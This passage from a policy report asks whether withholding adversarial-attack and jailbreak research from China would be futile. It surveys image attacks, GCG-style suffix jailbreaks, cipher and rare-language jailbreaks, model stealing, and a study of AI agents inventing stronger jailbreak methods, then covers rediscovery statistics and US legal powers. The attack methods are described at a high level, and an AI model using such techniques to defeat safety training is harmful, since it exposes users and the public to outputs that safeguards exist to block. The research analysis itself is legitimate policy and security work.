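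The targeted track suggests how much this helped. Tsinghua found in its own tests that targeted attacks did not transfer between models, so it attacked several models in common use. Its attacks still produced the chosen label 40.2% of the time, presumably because many defenders had built on those same models. A military classifier trained on private images might share nothing with any public model. Contestants could also submit their altered files directly to the defence, whereas an attacker in the field may have to fool a camera, with less control over what the model receives.

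Some contest skills carry over to real products. In Shanghai in 2018, the Facebook and Johns Hopkins team got Amazon's celebrity-recognition service to identify the event's host, Jiang Changjian, as Arnold Schwarzenegger. But a commercial service that customers can test is a much easier target than a military system that outsiders can't access.

The 2017 winners started from published attacks and publicly available models, so their success does not show what they would have found without those resources. Knowledge also flowed back to the West, because the Tsinghua team published both of its methods and their code. Athalye and Carlini used the released code and trained models to expose the denoiser's weakness. A team from Munich noticed that the winning defences of 2017 tended to filter out fine-grained noise, so it designed an attack that used smoother changes. The team took second place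 in the targeted track at NeurIPS the following year, ahead of every Tsinghua entry.

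## Do Chinese groups originate attack methods or extend Western ones?

The best-known types of attack on image classifiers and language models started mainly in the United States. Chinese groups began working on them later, and some of their extensions work better than the originals. This gives some support to an objection to the futility argument: if Chinese researchers mostly build on Western ideas, they might fall behind once those ideas stopped appearing. But the American methods also mostly extended older work, and Chinese groups were among the first to attack cars and voice assistants through their sensors.

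### Image attacks

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, trace their own method back through five earlier ones.

| First published | What the method added | Where the authors worked | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | A single step along the gradient's sign | Google | – |
| July 2016 | Many small steps | Google, OpenAI | 19 |
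| October 2017 | Momentum | Tsinghua, Intel Labs China | 15 |
| March 2018 | Random resizing of the image | Johns Hopkins and others | 5 |
| April 2019 | Shifted copies of the image | Tsinghua | 13 |
| August 2019 | Nesterov's form of momentum, dimmed copies | Huazhong, Peking University, Cornell | 4 |

The three steps led by Chinese universities came 15, 13 and 4 months after the previous step. The two later American steps came after 19 and 5 months. Six papers are a small sample, but there is no sign in them that Chinese groups were slower to see the next step. Every team in the table had read the earlier papers, so the gaps are not evidence about independent discovery.

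The 2019 attack changes where the attacker measures the gradient. Tsinghua's momentum attack measures it at the current image and adds it to a running total, g. Lin and colleagues first move the image provisionally in the direction of that total:

x_ahead = x_old + α · μ · g_old

α is again the step size, and μ sets how much of the old total to keep. The attacker measures the gradient at x_ahead instead of x_old. If the running total is about to push a pixel too far, the gradient at x_ahead already points back, so the attacker can correct one step sooner.

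The team also averaged the gradients from several copies of each picture, dimmed to half brightness, a quarter and so on. Moderate dimming changes a network's loss little, so each copy acts like a slightly different stand-in model. This gives the attacker some of the benefit of attacking several models while using only one. Combined with the resizing idea from Johns Hopkins and the shifting idea from Tsinghua, the attack fooled models hardened by adversarial training 93.5% of the time on average. The 2017 momentum attack succeeded less than half as often, though in a somewhat different test.

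Tsinghua and Johns Hopkins each improved on the other's work, and the 2019 method depended on both, so it is hard to call this a Western line that China followed. Some of the ingredients are also much older than the field. Momentum comes from a 1964 paper by the Soviet mathematician Boris Polyak, and the look-ahead version comes from a 1983 paper by Yurii Nesterov, also a Soviet mathematician. Dong and colleagues credit the idea of attacking several models together to earlier work from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Berkeley.

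### Language models

Gradients are harder to use on text than on images, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount the way they can change a pixel's brightness. In December 2017 a method called HotFlip used gradients to estimate which replacement of a letter or word would most increase the model's error. Three of its four authors were at the University of Oregon and one was at Nanjing University.

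The next few steps were American. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short phrases that would make a model fail on any text containing them. Their triggers cut accuracy on one part of a sentence-comparison test from 89.94% to 0.55%. *AutoPrompt* (2020) used a similar search for a benign purpose, to find prompts that bring out what a model has learned.

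*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., July 2023) used such a search to defeat safety training. The program finds a string of text, usually gibberish, that makes a model likely to comply when someone adds it to a forbidden request. The team worked at Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety, Google DeepMind and Bosch. Strings developed on small open-weight models also worked on commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude.

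This suffix attack, known as GCG, is probably the strongest example in either line of a method that originated in the West. Yet Zou and colleagues describe it as a simple extension of AutoPrompt and say that its main elements already existed in very similar forms. The largest change was to consider replacements anywhere in the string, whereas AutoPrompt fixed one position in advance. This change helped raise the success rate from 25% to 88% in a test of whether a model would produce a particular harmful sentence word for word.

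The suffix attack appeared thirty-three months after AutoPrompt, and no Chinese group published it first. For most of that time, nobody had much reason to try, because few open-weight models had been trained to refuse requests. Vicuna, the main model in the 2023 experiments, came out only that March. Still, American groups seem to have been closer to the idea. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) and *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) had described related search methods in February and March.

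American groups published several alternatives to the suffix attack in February 2024, seven months after it appeared. Of these, *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024) made the search much faster, and *COLD-Attack* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2024) produced more natural text. Four methods with authors at Chinese institutions appeared three months later, in May. The NeurIPS deadline also fell that month, which may explain part of the clustering and makes the exact gap less meaningful.

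One of the four, *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024), applied Tsinghua's 2017 idea to language models by adding a running average of past gradients to the suffix attack. Both researchers were at Peking University, and Wei did the work while visiting Berkeley. When they built one string to work on many requests, the average success rate on Vicuna rose from 38.1% to 48.6%, but they ran each attack only five times, and the results varied so much that chance could explain the difference. With a separate string for each request, the rate barely changed, from 75.0% to 76.0%. The paper came six and a half years after the idea was first used on images, but the suffix attack had existed for only the last ten months of that period.

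Another of the four, *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024), also borrowed from image attacks, including earlier work by the same researchers. They were based at Harbin Institute of Technology, a Tencent security laboratory and the University of California, Davis. A third, *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024), came from Carnegie Mellon, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. One of its authors, Matt Fredrikson, had also worked on the original suffix attack.

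Better results on small open-weight models do not always carry over to the systems people use. *AttnGCG* (2024), from American, British and Chinese universities, beat the original GCG attack in its tests but transferred poorly to the newest commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

### A count of 33 methods

*Claudini* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can invent attacks, collected 33 earlier methods of this type as a starting point. It lists their authors but not their institutions, so the count below was made for this report, based on where the authors are known to have worked. It is approximate, and a few entries could belong in another column. "American only" means a method had authors at an American institution and none at a Chinese one, whatever other countries were involved.

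| Period | American only | Chinese only | Both | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to July 2023 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Later 2023 and 2024 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 18 |
| 2025 and 2026 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 33 |

About 18 of the methods had authors at American institutions and about ten had authors at Chinese ones. All six methods up to and including the suffix attack were American, which fits the view that the United States started this line of research and China joined it. Since then the counts have been much closer, with 12 American and ten Chinese methods out of 27. The eight in the "Neither" column came from Germany, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and South Korea, so an agreement between the United States and its closest allies might not cover all of them either.

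The sample is biased because the researchers chose methods that optimise a string of text, which excludes most jailbreaks written by hand or by a second language model.

*Claudini* also compares the methods using the same amount of computation for each, which gives a rough indication of their quality. Six of the later methods beat the original suffix attack, and five of those six had authors at Chinese institutions: Harbin and Tencent's method, Zhang and Wei's, *AttnGCG*, one from Dalian University of Technology, and one led from Singapore with a co-author at Sun Yat-sen University. The sixth came from the National University of Singapore and Princeton. Half of the ten Chinese or partly Chinese methods improved on the original, compared with one of the 15 others tested.

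This comparison favors direct refinements of the suffix attack. The test measures how well a method can force a model to produce random words when the attacker has full access to the model. Many of the Western methods were designed to write readable text or to work without access, and such methods do badly on this test. For example, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), with authors at Anthropic and elsewhere, came near the bottom. Its method tries many random variations of a request and also works on images and speech.

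Some of the improvement may also come from better settings. When the researchers tuned the original suffix attack automatically, its average loss (lower is better for the attacker) fell from 4.43 to 3.26, close to the best untuned successor's 3.23. But with tuning, the Harbin and Tencent method reached 2.51 and the momentum method 2.74, so at least these two seem to be real advances.

The Chinese groups in this sample mostly extended an American method, and did it well. This habit is not peculiar to Chinese groups. Zhang (2026), of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, points out in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that an attack paper can often establish its novelty by applying a known technique to a new target. Zhang thinks this is one reason the field produces more attacks than defences. At security conferences, attack papers in Zhang's sample outnumbered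 defence papers by 189 to 90.

### The same people in both lines

Two members of the 2017 Tsinghua team later worked on suffix attacks. Xiaolin Hu was still at Tsinghua when he co-wrote one in October 2024. Tianyu Pang had moved to Sea AI Lab, a company laboratory in Singapore, by the time he co-wrote the Singapore-led method in the comparison above. A third member, Yinpeng Dong, has turned at least partly to defence, and in 2025 he helped produce a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 trained to be safer.

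American researchers also moved from images to text. Nicholas Carlini, who helped break Tsinghua's denoiser in 2018, co-wrote the 2023 suffix attack paper. Cihang Xie developed the resizing method at Johns Hopkins and later worked on *AttnGCG* at the University of California, Santa Cruz, with a co-author at Peking University.

Skill in one kind of attack evidently carries over to the next, so China's large number of image-attack researchers is a reason to expect competent work on the next kind of model. Pang's later work is counted as Singapore's, but his collaborators in China learn from it at least as early as anyone else.

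### Areas where Chinese groups were early

Chinese groups' strongest claim to originality is in attacks on physical devices. In August 2016 researchers from Zhejiang University and the security company Qihoo 360 showed that they could blind or deceive a Tesla's sensors. Other researchers had already fooled a laser sensor and a camera of the kind used in self-driving cars, but attacks on a production car's driver-assistance system were new. A year later a Zhejiang team published DolphinAttack, which used ultrasound, which people can't hear, to give commands to voice assistants. Two researchers at Princeton reported the same effect that month.

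In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab made a Tesla steer into the oncoming lane by putting a few small stickers on the road. American researchers had fooled a road-sign classifier with stickers in 2017, but Keen's engineers attacked a complete commercial car. This sort of work depends on hardware skills and access to the product, which a group can't get from reading papers and wouldn't lose if Western publication were restricted.

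The record is more mixed for jailbreaks. Safety training works less well on requests that are encoded or written in languages that are rare in the training data. Researchers at Berkeley showed in July 2023 that a simple encoding could get past it. The following month, a team from Tencent AI Lab and two campuses of the Chinese University of Hong Kong published a broader study of ciphers. In October 2023, a group at Brown University and one centred on Alibaba's DAMO Academy published papers a week apart, both reporting that translating a request into a less common language could defeat the safety training of leading models.

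Chinese institutions have also built their own safety tests, partly because English tests miss problems that arise in Chinese. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, launched a broad benchmark in April 2024 that included signs of power-seeking. But the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI.

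That issue also gives some evidence for the objection that China relies on foreign research. It describes a CAICT report whose four authors include people affiliated with the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. The report's account of new security risks draws on a jailbreak study from CISPA, a German research centre, and on a list of language-model vulnerabilities from an international software-security group. Tencent's research institute has used the same list. These officials clearly follow foreign work closely, but people writing a policy report cite whatever is convenient, so their citations are little evidence of what Chinese laboratories could produce alone.

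### Company laboratories

Tencent has the most varied work of the Chinese companies, with the Tesla research, the cipher study and two of the 33 suffix methods. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), which presents the second of these methods, also had authors at Soochow University and the University of Alberta. The method is meant to make the search more efficient. It did slightly worse than the original attack in the *Claudini* comparison.

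The other companies have concentrated on different problems. Baidu released AdvBox, a free toolkit for generating adversarial examples, after similar toolkits had appeared in the United States and Germany. In 2023, Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, and Tsinghua launched a platform for testing the safety of AI models, which is closer to a product than to research. The security company 360 took part in a 2025 study of which parts of an adversarial suffix matter. Huawei's recent work is mainly on evaluation. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares the safety of 32 open-weight and eight commercial models.

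Most of this work helps a company protect its own services. As Zhang notes, firms in either country have little reason to publish what they know about defence in particular, so the literature probably understates it.

### Military-linked universities

Some Chinese researchers with military ties publish in the same journals and conferences as everyone else. In 2021 a team from Zhejiang University and the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research academy, described a pattern that covers a whole vehicle and hides it from object-detection software at many angles and distances. Researchers at Beihang University, which has long-standing ties to the defence industry, published a similar method that year. Such camouflage has obvious military uses, and both teams extended American work from 2019, written at the University of Central Florida with a co-author at the US Army Research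 Laboratory.

Harbin Institute of Technology belongs to a group of seven universities with close ties to the defence industry, and the United States has restricted exports to it since 2020. Even so, the method it developed with Tencent and the University of California, Davis, is among the strongest of the 33 suffix attacks, and anyone can read it for free.

The US military also takes an interest in open research. The US Army, the Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, supported the work behind the fast attack of February 2024, and its authors published it in full.

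## Would Chinese researchers find withheld results for themselves?

Chinese researchers would probably find most general attack methods for themselves, many of them within a year. A fault in one closed system could take them much longer, or they might never find it. The futility argument claims that China would "soon" find whatever the West withheld. For that to be true, Chinese researchers must be able to find the result, at least one group must look for it, and that group must succeed before the withholding country has gained much from the delay. China's publications and contest results are good evidence only of ability.

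### A model of lead time

Suppose that groups outside the withholding countries find a given result at a combined rate of r per year. If the chance of discovery is the same every month, the probability that the result is still secret after t years is

P(t) = e^(−rt)

and the average lead time is 1/r years. For illustration, suppose Chinese groups would find the result at a rate of one a year, and groups in third countries would find it at the same rate and publish it. Then r is 2, and withholding buys six months on average. If the third countries withhold too, only the Chinese rate matters and the average lead is twelve months.

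| | Third countries publish | Third countries withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Combined rate | 2 a year | 1 a year |
| Average lead | 6 months | 12 months |
| Time until half of such secrets are out | 4.2 months | 8.3 months |
| Chance of lasting three months | 61% | 78% |
| Chance of lasting one year | 14% | 37% |
| Chance of lasting two years | 2% | 14% |

Results differ in difficulty, so using an average rate in the formula can greatly understate the lead. Suppose half of all results are easy, with a rate of four a year, and half are hard, with a rate of one every five years. The average rate is 2.1 a year, which gives a lead of less than six months. But the easy results stay secret for three months on average and the hard ones for five years, so the true average lead is more than two and a half years, nearly all of it from the hard results.

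The model also adds the Chinese and third-country rates together, which is right only if the groups work independently. They read the same papers and test on the same open-weight models, so several of them often have the same idea at once. If third-country groups always found a result in the same month as Chinese ones, their agreement to withhold it would not delay its rediscovery. The Western team that made the discovery probably succeeded because earlier papers had brought the result within reach, and Chinese researchers who read those papers may be only weeks behind. The risk of rediscovery is therefore likely to be highest soon after the discovery.

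Withholding results could also slow the search for them, because researchers can currently read everything published. If a long restriction halved both rates in the example, the average lead would double to twelve months, even with third countries publishing. Withholding a single paper would hardly change the rates.

### Attack papers that arrived together

In March 2024, two teams published almost the same attack on commercial language models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the kind of access OpenAI sold to customers. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) exploited the same mathematical property to estimate the internal width of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a rough guide to a model's size, at about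 4,096. The second paper describes the first team's approach as concurrent and very similar to its own.

The second team's paper came out more than three years after the first team had the idea, but only about five months after anyone had a strong reason to pursue it. In a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the first team's members say that they had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial services. They built a working version in November and warned the affected companies in December.

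The closest examples of simultaneous discovery by Chinese and Western groups are the two papers on jailbreaks in less common languages, which groups at Brown University and Alibaba published a week apart, and the ultrasound attacks on voice assistants that researchers at Zhejiang University and Princeton reported in the same month. Because the gaps were so short, the later group in each case almost certainly did its work before it could read the earlier paper.

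These pairs show that rapid independent discovery happens, but not how often, because duplicated results are easier to notice than results that nobody else has found. Estimating the frequency would require knowing what share of all results a second group found within a fixed period. If one in ten were duplicated within three months, the average lead under the model would be about two years and five months. If half were, it would be about four months. Nobody seems to have measured this share for adversarial machine learning.

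### How often people find the same software flaw

Software security has better data, because governments and companies have long had to decide whether to keep a flaw secret or get it fixed. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits, programs that use software flaws, collected by a private group of researchers between 2002 and 2016. Other people had found and disclosed about 40% of the underlying flaws by the end of the period. In a typical year, they disclosed 5.7% of those still in the collection.

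The two researchers used 127 of the exploits to estimate how long a flaw lasts. They considered several statistical models and chose the constant-rate model used above, which gave an average life of 6.9 years. The model's predictions can be compared with the times they observed.

| Share of flaws disclosed by others | Predicted time | Observed time |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
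| One half | 4.8 years | 5.1 years |
| Three quarters | 9.6 years | 9.5 years |

The model does well except at the beginning, when people found flaws faster than it predicts. A mixture of easy and hard flaws would produce this pattern.

An average life of 6.9 years implies that others would find about 13% of flaws in a year, more than twice the 5.7% figure. Part of the difference is probably because the stockpile used for the 5.7% figure also contained flaws that programmers had removed by accident while rewriting code. Both percentages could also be too low for judging a rival's progress, since they count only public disclosures, and a foreign intelligence agency that found one of these flaws would have had good reason to keep it secret.

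In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws in widely used software and found that in 12.7% of cases, at least two parties had independently reported the same flaw. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for the Android phone system. For both products, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. Some bunching is inevitable because companies soon repair the flaws they know about, but the Heartbleed flaw, in software that protects internet traffic, went unnoticed for three years before Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

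These figures come from a revised version of the study. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) explained that the original had counted some automatic reports, and repeat reports from the same person, as independent discoveries. They also withdrew a claim that their rates applied to the secret flaws held by the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service. Somebody else had found one of five serious flaws linked to the agency before hackers leaked them, but five is too few to give a reliable rate.

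A newer and larger study gives similar results. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, collected more than 31,000 reports on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The last column below converts their figures into an average lead, assuming that second finders could report a flaw until it was repaired and did so at a constant rate.

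| Version | Flaws found again | Average time to repair | Implied average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, public release | 8.6% | 81 days | 2.4 years |
| Firefox, public release | 9.3% | 74 days | 2.1 years |
| Chromium, development version | 4.3% | 12 days | 9 months |
| Firefox, development version | 12.4% | 103 days | 2.1 years |

Although almost 1,300 outsiders had reported flaws in Chromium's public releases, a typical flaw there would have stayed secret for a year or more. If rediscoveries cluster early, flaws not rediscovered in the first few weeks would stay secret even longer than the table suggests.

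### Why attack methods are different

These studies probably understate how quickly a second group would find a general attack method. A software flaw is a mistake in one place in one program, and a large program may contain thousands, so two skilled people can search it for months and find different ones. A general attack exploits something about how models learn, so researchers can discover it on almost any open-weight model. A software company can also repair a flaw before others find it, while most weaknesses of neural networks remain for others to find.

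A rival may not need the same method. Ablon and Bogart point out that different people might rarely find the same flaw because there are usually others to find. If so, withholding one flaw does little to protect a system, since the rival can break in through another. But the low overlap helps a government that wants to save an attack for its own use, because it loses the attack only if the rival finds and repairs that particular weakness.

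A fault in one closed AI system is more like a software flaw, and may be harder to find. The code of Chromium and Firefox is public. Ablon and Bogart found that flaws lasted about as long in programs with public code as in those with private code, an average of 6.5 and 6.9 years, but anyone who can get a copy of a private program can at least run it. Chinese researchers may have no copy of an American military classifier and no way to send it test images. For such a system, a rediscovery rate close to zero is plausible unless someone steals the model or the finding.

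### AI is making duplicate discoveries more common

The studies of browsers and exploits used data from before AI models were good at finding flaws. Evidence from Linux, the free operating system that runs many of the world's servers, suggests that the rates have since risen. Willy Tarreau, one of its maintainers, said in comments quoted by Willison (2026) that reports to its security team had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. He said that most of the recent reports were correct, and that the team now saw cases every day of different people reporting the same flaw, which had never happened before.

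In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called flaws detected by AI "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. The Linux project now tells people to report them publicly. Researchers who run similar tools on the same code tend to find the same flaws, so keeping one secret gains little.

AI agents can also invent attack methods. In the *Claudini* experiment, each agent had the 33 earlier methods, their results and a program that scored new methods on a set of training targets. The agent proposed a method, wrote the code, checked the score and tried again. The table gives the loss on targets the agent never saw, where a lower loss means a stronger attack.

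| Source of the method | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (China) | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (United States) | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 (United States) | 2.10 |
| Strongest published method, tuned automatically | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 (China) | 3.64 |
| Strongest published method, original settings | 4.02 |

All four agents improved on every published method in its original form, although GLM-5.1 did not beat the best tuned one. The difference between Kimi and Opus is too small to be meaningful. The methods Kimi and Opus developed also worked outside the exercise, succeeding every time against a large Meta model that its developers had hardened against prompt injection. The best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded 82% of the time.

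This is strong evidence that withholding results would be futile. A Chinese model matched one of the best American models of its generation at inventing attacks. GLM-5.1's poor result hardly matters, because a country needs only one good model. Kimi and Opus also independently reached the same central idea, as the model's critics would expect of two researchers who had read the same 33 papers. In a separate test, two runs of Opus produced quite different methods that succeeded 75% and 80% of the time, so someone who misses a withheld method may find another that works about as well.

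The researchers also ran Opus and GPT-5.5 without the library, giving them only the original suffix attack and internet access. Opus's best loss on its training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the library. GPT-5.5's was 6.03, compared with 1.06. Published work helped a great deal, even though Opus found one more published method online. Even without the library, Opus did better than the strongest published method in its original form, which had a loss of 3.78 on the same targets.

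This second result is weaker evidence for withholding than it first appears. The 33 methods are already public, and the *Claudini* researchers have also released their new methods and code. A restriction introduced now could only remove later papers, a much smaller loss than going from 33 methods to one, though it might add up over several years. The test also measured how good the attacks became, not how many months the missing papers would have saved, and it did not include a Chinese model.

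The kind of paper matters too. The agents made most of their progress by combining parts of published methods and adjusting the settings, and rarely had a wholly new idea. If the West withheld a new combination of known methods, a Chinese agent could probably reproduce it quickly. A wholly new idea would be more likely to stay secret, at least from agents like these. The researchers think their set-up, which made the agents fully test every idea, may have limited them, and they regard the results as a lower limit on what agents can do.

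### What a Chinese group would need

Chinese researchers have plenty of models to develop general attacks on. The *Claudini* agents developed their methods on small open-weight models from Alibaba, Meta and Google, and those methods then succeeded against a much larger model. If American companies stopped releasing open-weight models, the Chinese ones would still be available. Commercial models are harder to study, but the two attacks of March 2024 needed only paid access, and Finlayson and colleagues estimated that theirs cost under $1,000.

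The work also needs little computing power. In the main *Claudini* run, Opus tested 100 methods on five targets each, with a limit of 10^17 operations. If that limit applied to each target, the total was at most 5 × 10^19 operations. One high-end AI chip running at a realistic 200 trillion operations a second could do this in about three days, not counting the computing needed to run the agent. Limits on chip exports can slow the training of large models, but they would not stop work on this scale.

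China also has plenty of skilled researchers, since nine of the ten institutions that publish the most in the field are Chinese. It is less certain that any of them would look for a particular result. Carlini's team left its own idea unused for three years because it seemed to have no interesting application, and a Chinese group might likewise ignore a withheld result whose value was not obvious. Researchers are less likely to overlook a result when the target is important. Chinese agencies have strong reasons to look for ways to defeat American military AI, whether or not American researchers publish.

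China's AI models are slightly behind the best American ones, which could give the United States a short lead in automated discovery. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October the research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. If models can find an attack easily once they reach a certain level of ability, but not before, the lead will be about as long as the gap between the models. On these estimates that is three to seven months, or somewhat longer if an American company finds the attack with a model it has not yet released.

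### Does a lead of months matter?

RAND's point that even a few months' lead could matter was about technical knowledge of AI in general, where a company can extend its lead by using a better model to help build the next one. Attack methods offer less opportunity for this. The value of a few extra months depends mostly on what the country holding the secret can do in that time.

If the owner can repair the weakness, a few months of secrecy may be enough. Chromium's developers took 81 days on average to repair a flaw in a public release. A secret has a 64% chance of lasting that long if the discovery rate is two a year, and an 80% chance if it is one a year. Carlini and colleagues warned companies about three months before they published, and OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The delay was useful but required no government restriction,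 and everyone could read the paper afterwards.

Delay helps much less when there is no good repair. Researchers have known about adversarial examples in image-recognition networks since 2013 and still can't reliably prevent them. Keeping a new variant secret for six months would mostly postpone the same problem, unless the system's owner used the time to take it out of service or add another safeguard.

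A military that wants to save an attack for a future war needs a much longer lead, because it doesn't know when the war will come. The chance that a secret lasts five years is less than 1% at a discovery rate of one a year, and about 48% at the rate Ablon and Bogart found for software flaws. A general method would therefore be a poor choice to stockpile, but a fault in a particular Chinese system might be worth keeping, provided its owners didn't happen to remove it when they retrained the model.

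If AI progress sped up, as in RAND's example, a six-month lead would cover more new models and more research. But the AI behind that speedup would also help rivals rediscover withheld results. If research and rediscovery both became twice as fast, the average lead would fall from six months to three, and the withholding country would get about as much done during its lead as before. It would get more done only if its own research sped up more than its rival's rediscovery, and the near-tie between Kimi and Opus gives little reason to expect that for attack research.

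## What could one government legally restrict, and what would escape it?

The United States government has no general power to stop a university from posting a jailbreak paper online. It can keep its own research secret and attach conditions to research it pays for, but export rules exempt published work and courts rarely let officials block publication in advance. Even a law that overcame these limits would not cover the papers with no American author, which make up about four-fifths of the field.

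To see what each power covers, suppose a team at an American university finds a jailbreak that works on most language models. The team used its own funds and no secret information, and plans to post the paper next week.

### Classification and contracts

Classification is the strongest power but covers the least. A 2009 executive order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. They can't classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. They therefore can't classify the team's jailbreak.

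The government has far more control over a contractor who tests a military image classifier, because the findings belong to its own programme. Officials can classify them, and staff with access to secrets usually sign agreements to submit their writing for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld such an agreement signed by a former CIA officer. Many Pentagon contracts also forbid releasing unclassified results without permission, except for fundamental research. These powers cover faults in closed military systems, the findings Chinese researchers are least likely to rediscover.

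The main policy on university science is National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued in 1985. Under it, officials are supposed to classify federally funded fundamental research when national security requires control, and otherwise leave it unrestricted except as statutes provide. The directive was still in force in March 2026, according to *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a review of recent policy by the law firm Mayer Brown. Because it is a presidential directive, a president could withdraw it without asking Congress.

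Two older statutes do apply to private research. One covers nuclear weapons information, even when a private citizen works it out alone. The other lets the government impose secrecy on an invention when somebody applies for a patent on it. The jailbreak team would be affected only if it tried to patent its attack.

### Export controls

American export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. Explaining a controlled technology to a Chinese student in a California laboratory can require a licence, as sending the plans to Beijing would. But the rules don't apply to unclassified technology that researchers have published, and posting a paper on a public website counts as publishing it.

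The fundamental research exclusion protects the work before publication. It covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, provided that the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to Mayer Brown, the exclusion generally allows collaboration even with citizens of countries that worry the government. The jailbreak team could have a Chinese member and still need no licence. A company that planned to keep the same attack private would not qualify, and might need a licence to share it with a colleague in China, depending on the technology.

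Congress gave the Commerce Department a way to control new technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Before controlling an "emerging" technology, officials must consider:

- how far other countries have developed it
- what controls would do to its development in the United States
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

The first and third questions are close to the futility argument. On both, the case for controlling attack methods in general would be weak, since Chinese institutions contribute to 27% of the papers and anyone can test an attack on an open-weight model. But officials only have to consider the answers, so an administration could impose controls anyway. The State Department must then ask international control bodies to adopt the same controls. If those bodies have not done so within three years, officials can review whether to keep the controls without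 them.

The same Act requires a process for judging foreign availability, meaning whether a foreign item is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantities to make the American control ineffective. This test suits machine tools better than ideas, because a single published paper is enough for every reader in the world. Applied sensibly, it would count against controlling a jailbreak method that laboratories in several countries could match, but not against controlling information about an unpublished fault in an American weapon system, since no foreign supplier has that information.

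Even if jailbreaks were found to be an emerging technology, the team could still post its paper, because the exclusion for published work would still apply. To prevent that, the Commerce Department would have to rewrite the exclusion, as officials did for encryption software in the 1990s.

### Sanctions and the NeurIPS episode

Sanctions lists restrict dealings with named people and organisations. They could stop an American from doing paid work for a listed company, but posting a paper publicly is not a transaction with anyone on a list. Federal law also generally prevents the president from using emergency sanctions powers to block the exchange of information. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

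NeurIPS, the conference that held the 2017 attack contest, showed in 2026 how easily an organisation can go further than these laws require. On 23 March it published an author handbook that linked to a Treasury search tool covering many kinds of sanctions. The handbook appeared to bar submissions from every institution in the tool's database, including Huawei and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. The Wire China, a news magazine, reported that the bar seemed to extend to their collaborators. Yet all four companies are on a Treasury list that restricts investment in their securities, not the review of their papers.

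The China Computer Federation, a professional society, responded two days later. It urged Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it, and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, according to Huanqiu's Chinese news report *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* (2026). At least six scholars publicly refused senior reviewing roles, as *Wired* reported in *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* (2026). Outside China, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, also refused to review.

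The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's main association of scientists, went furthest. In its *Statement* (2026) of 27 March, it stopped taking applications to fund attendance at the conference and said it would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements in applications for its grants. But it promised to recognise the influence of papers that Chinese societies had evaluated fairly.

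NeurIPS reversed the policy later that day, four days after publishing the handbook. Baptista reported for Reuters that the restrictions now applied only to those on the Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals list, which is often used against militants and drug traffickers. In an apology still on its website in late November, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said it had never intended to restrict participation beyond what the law required.

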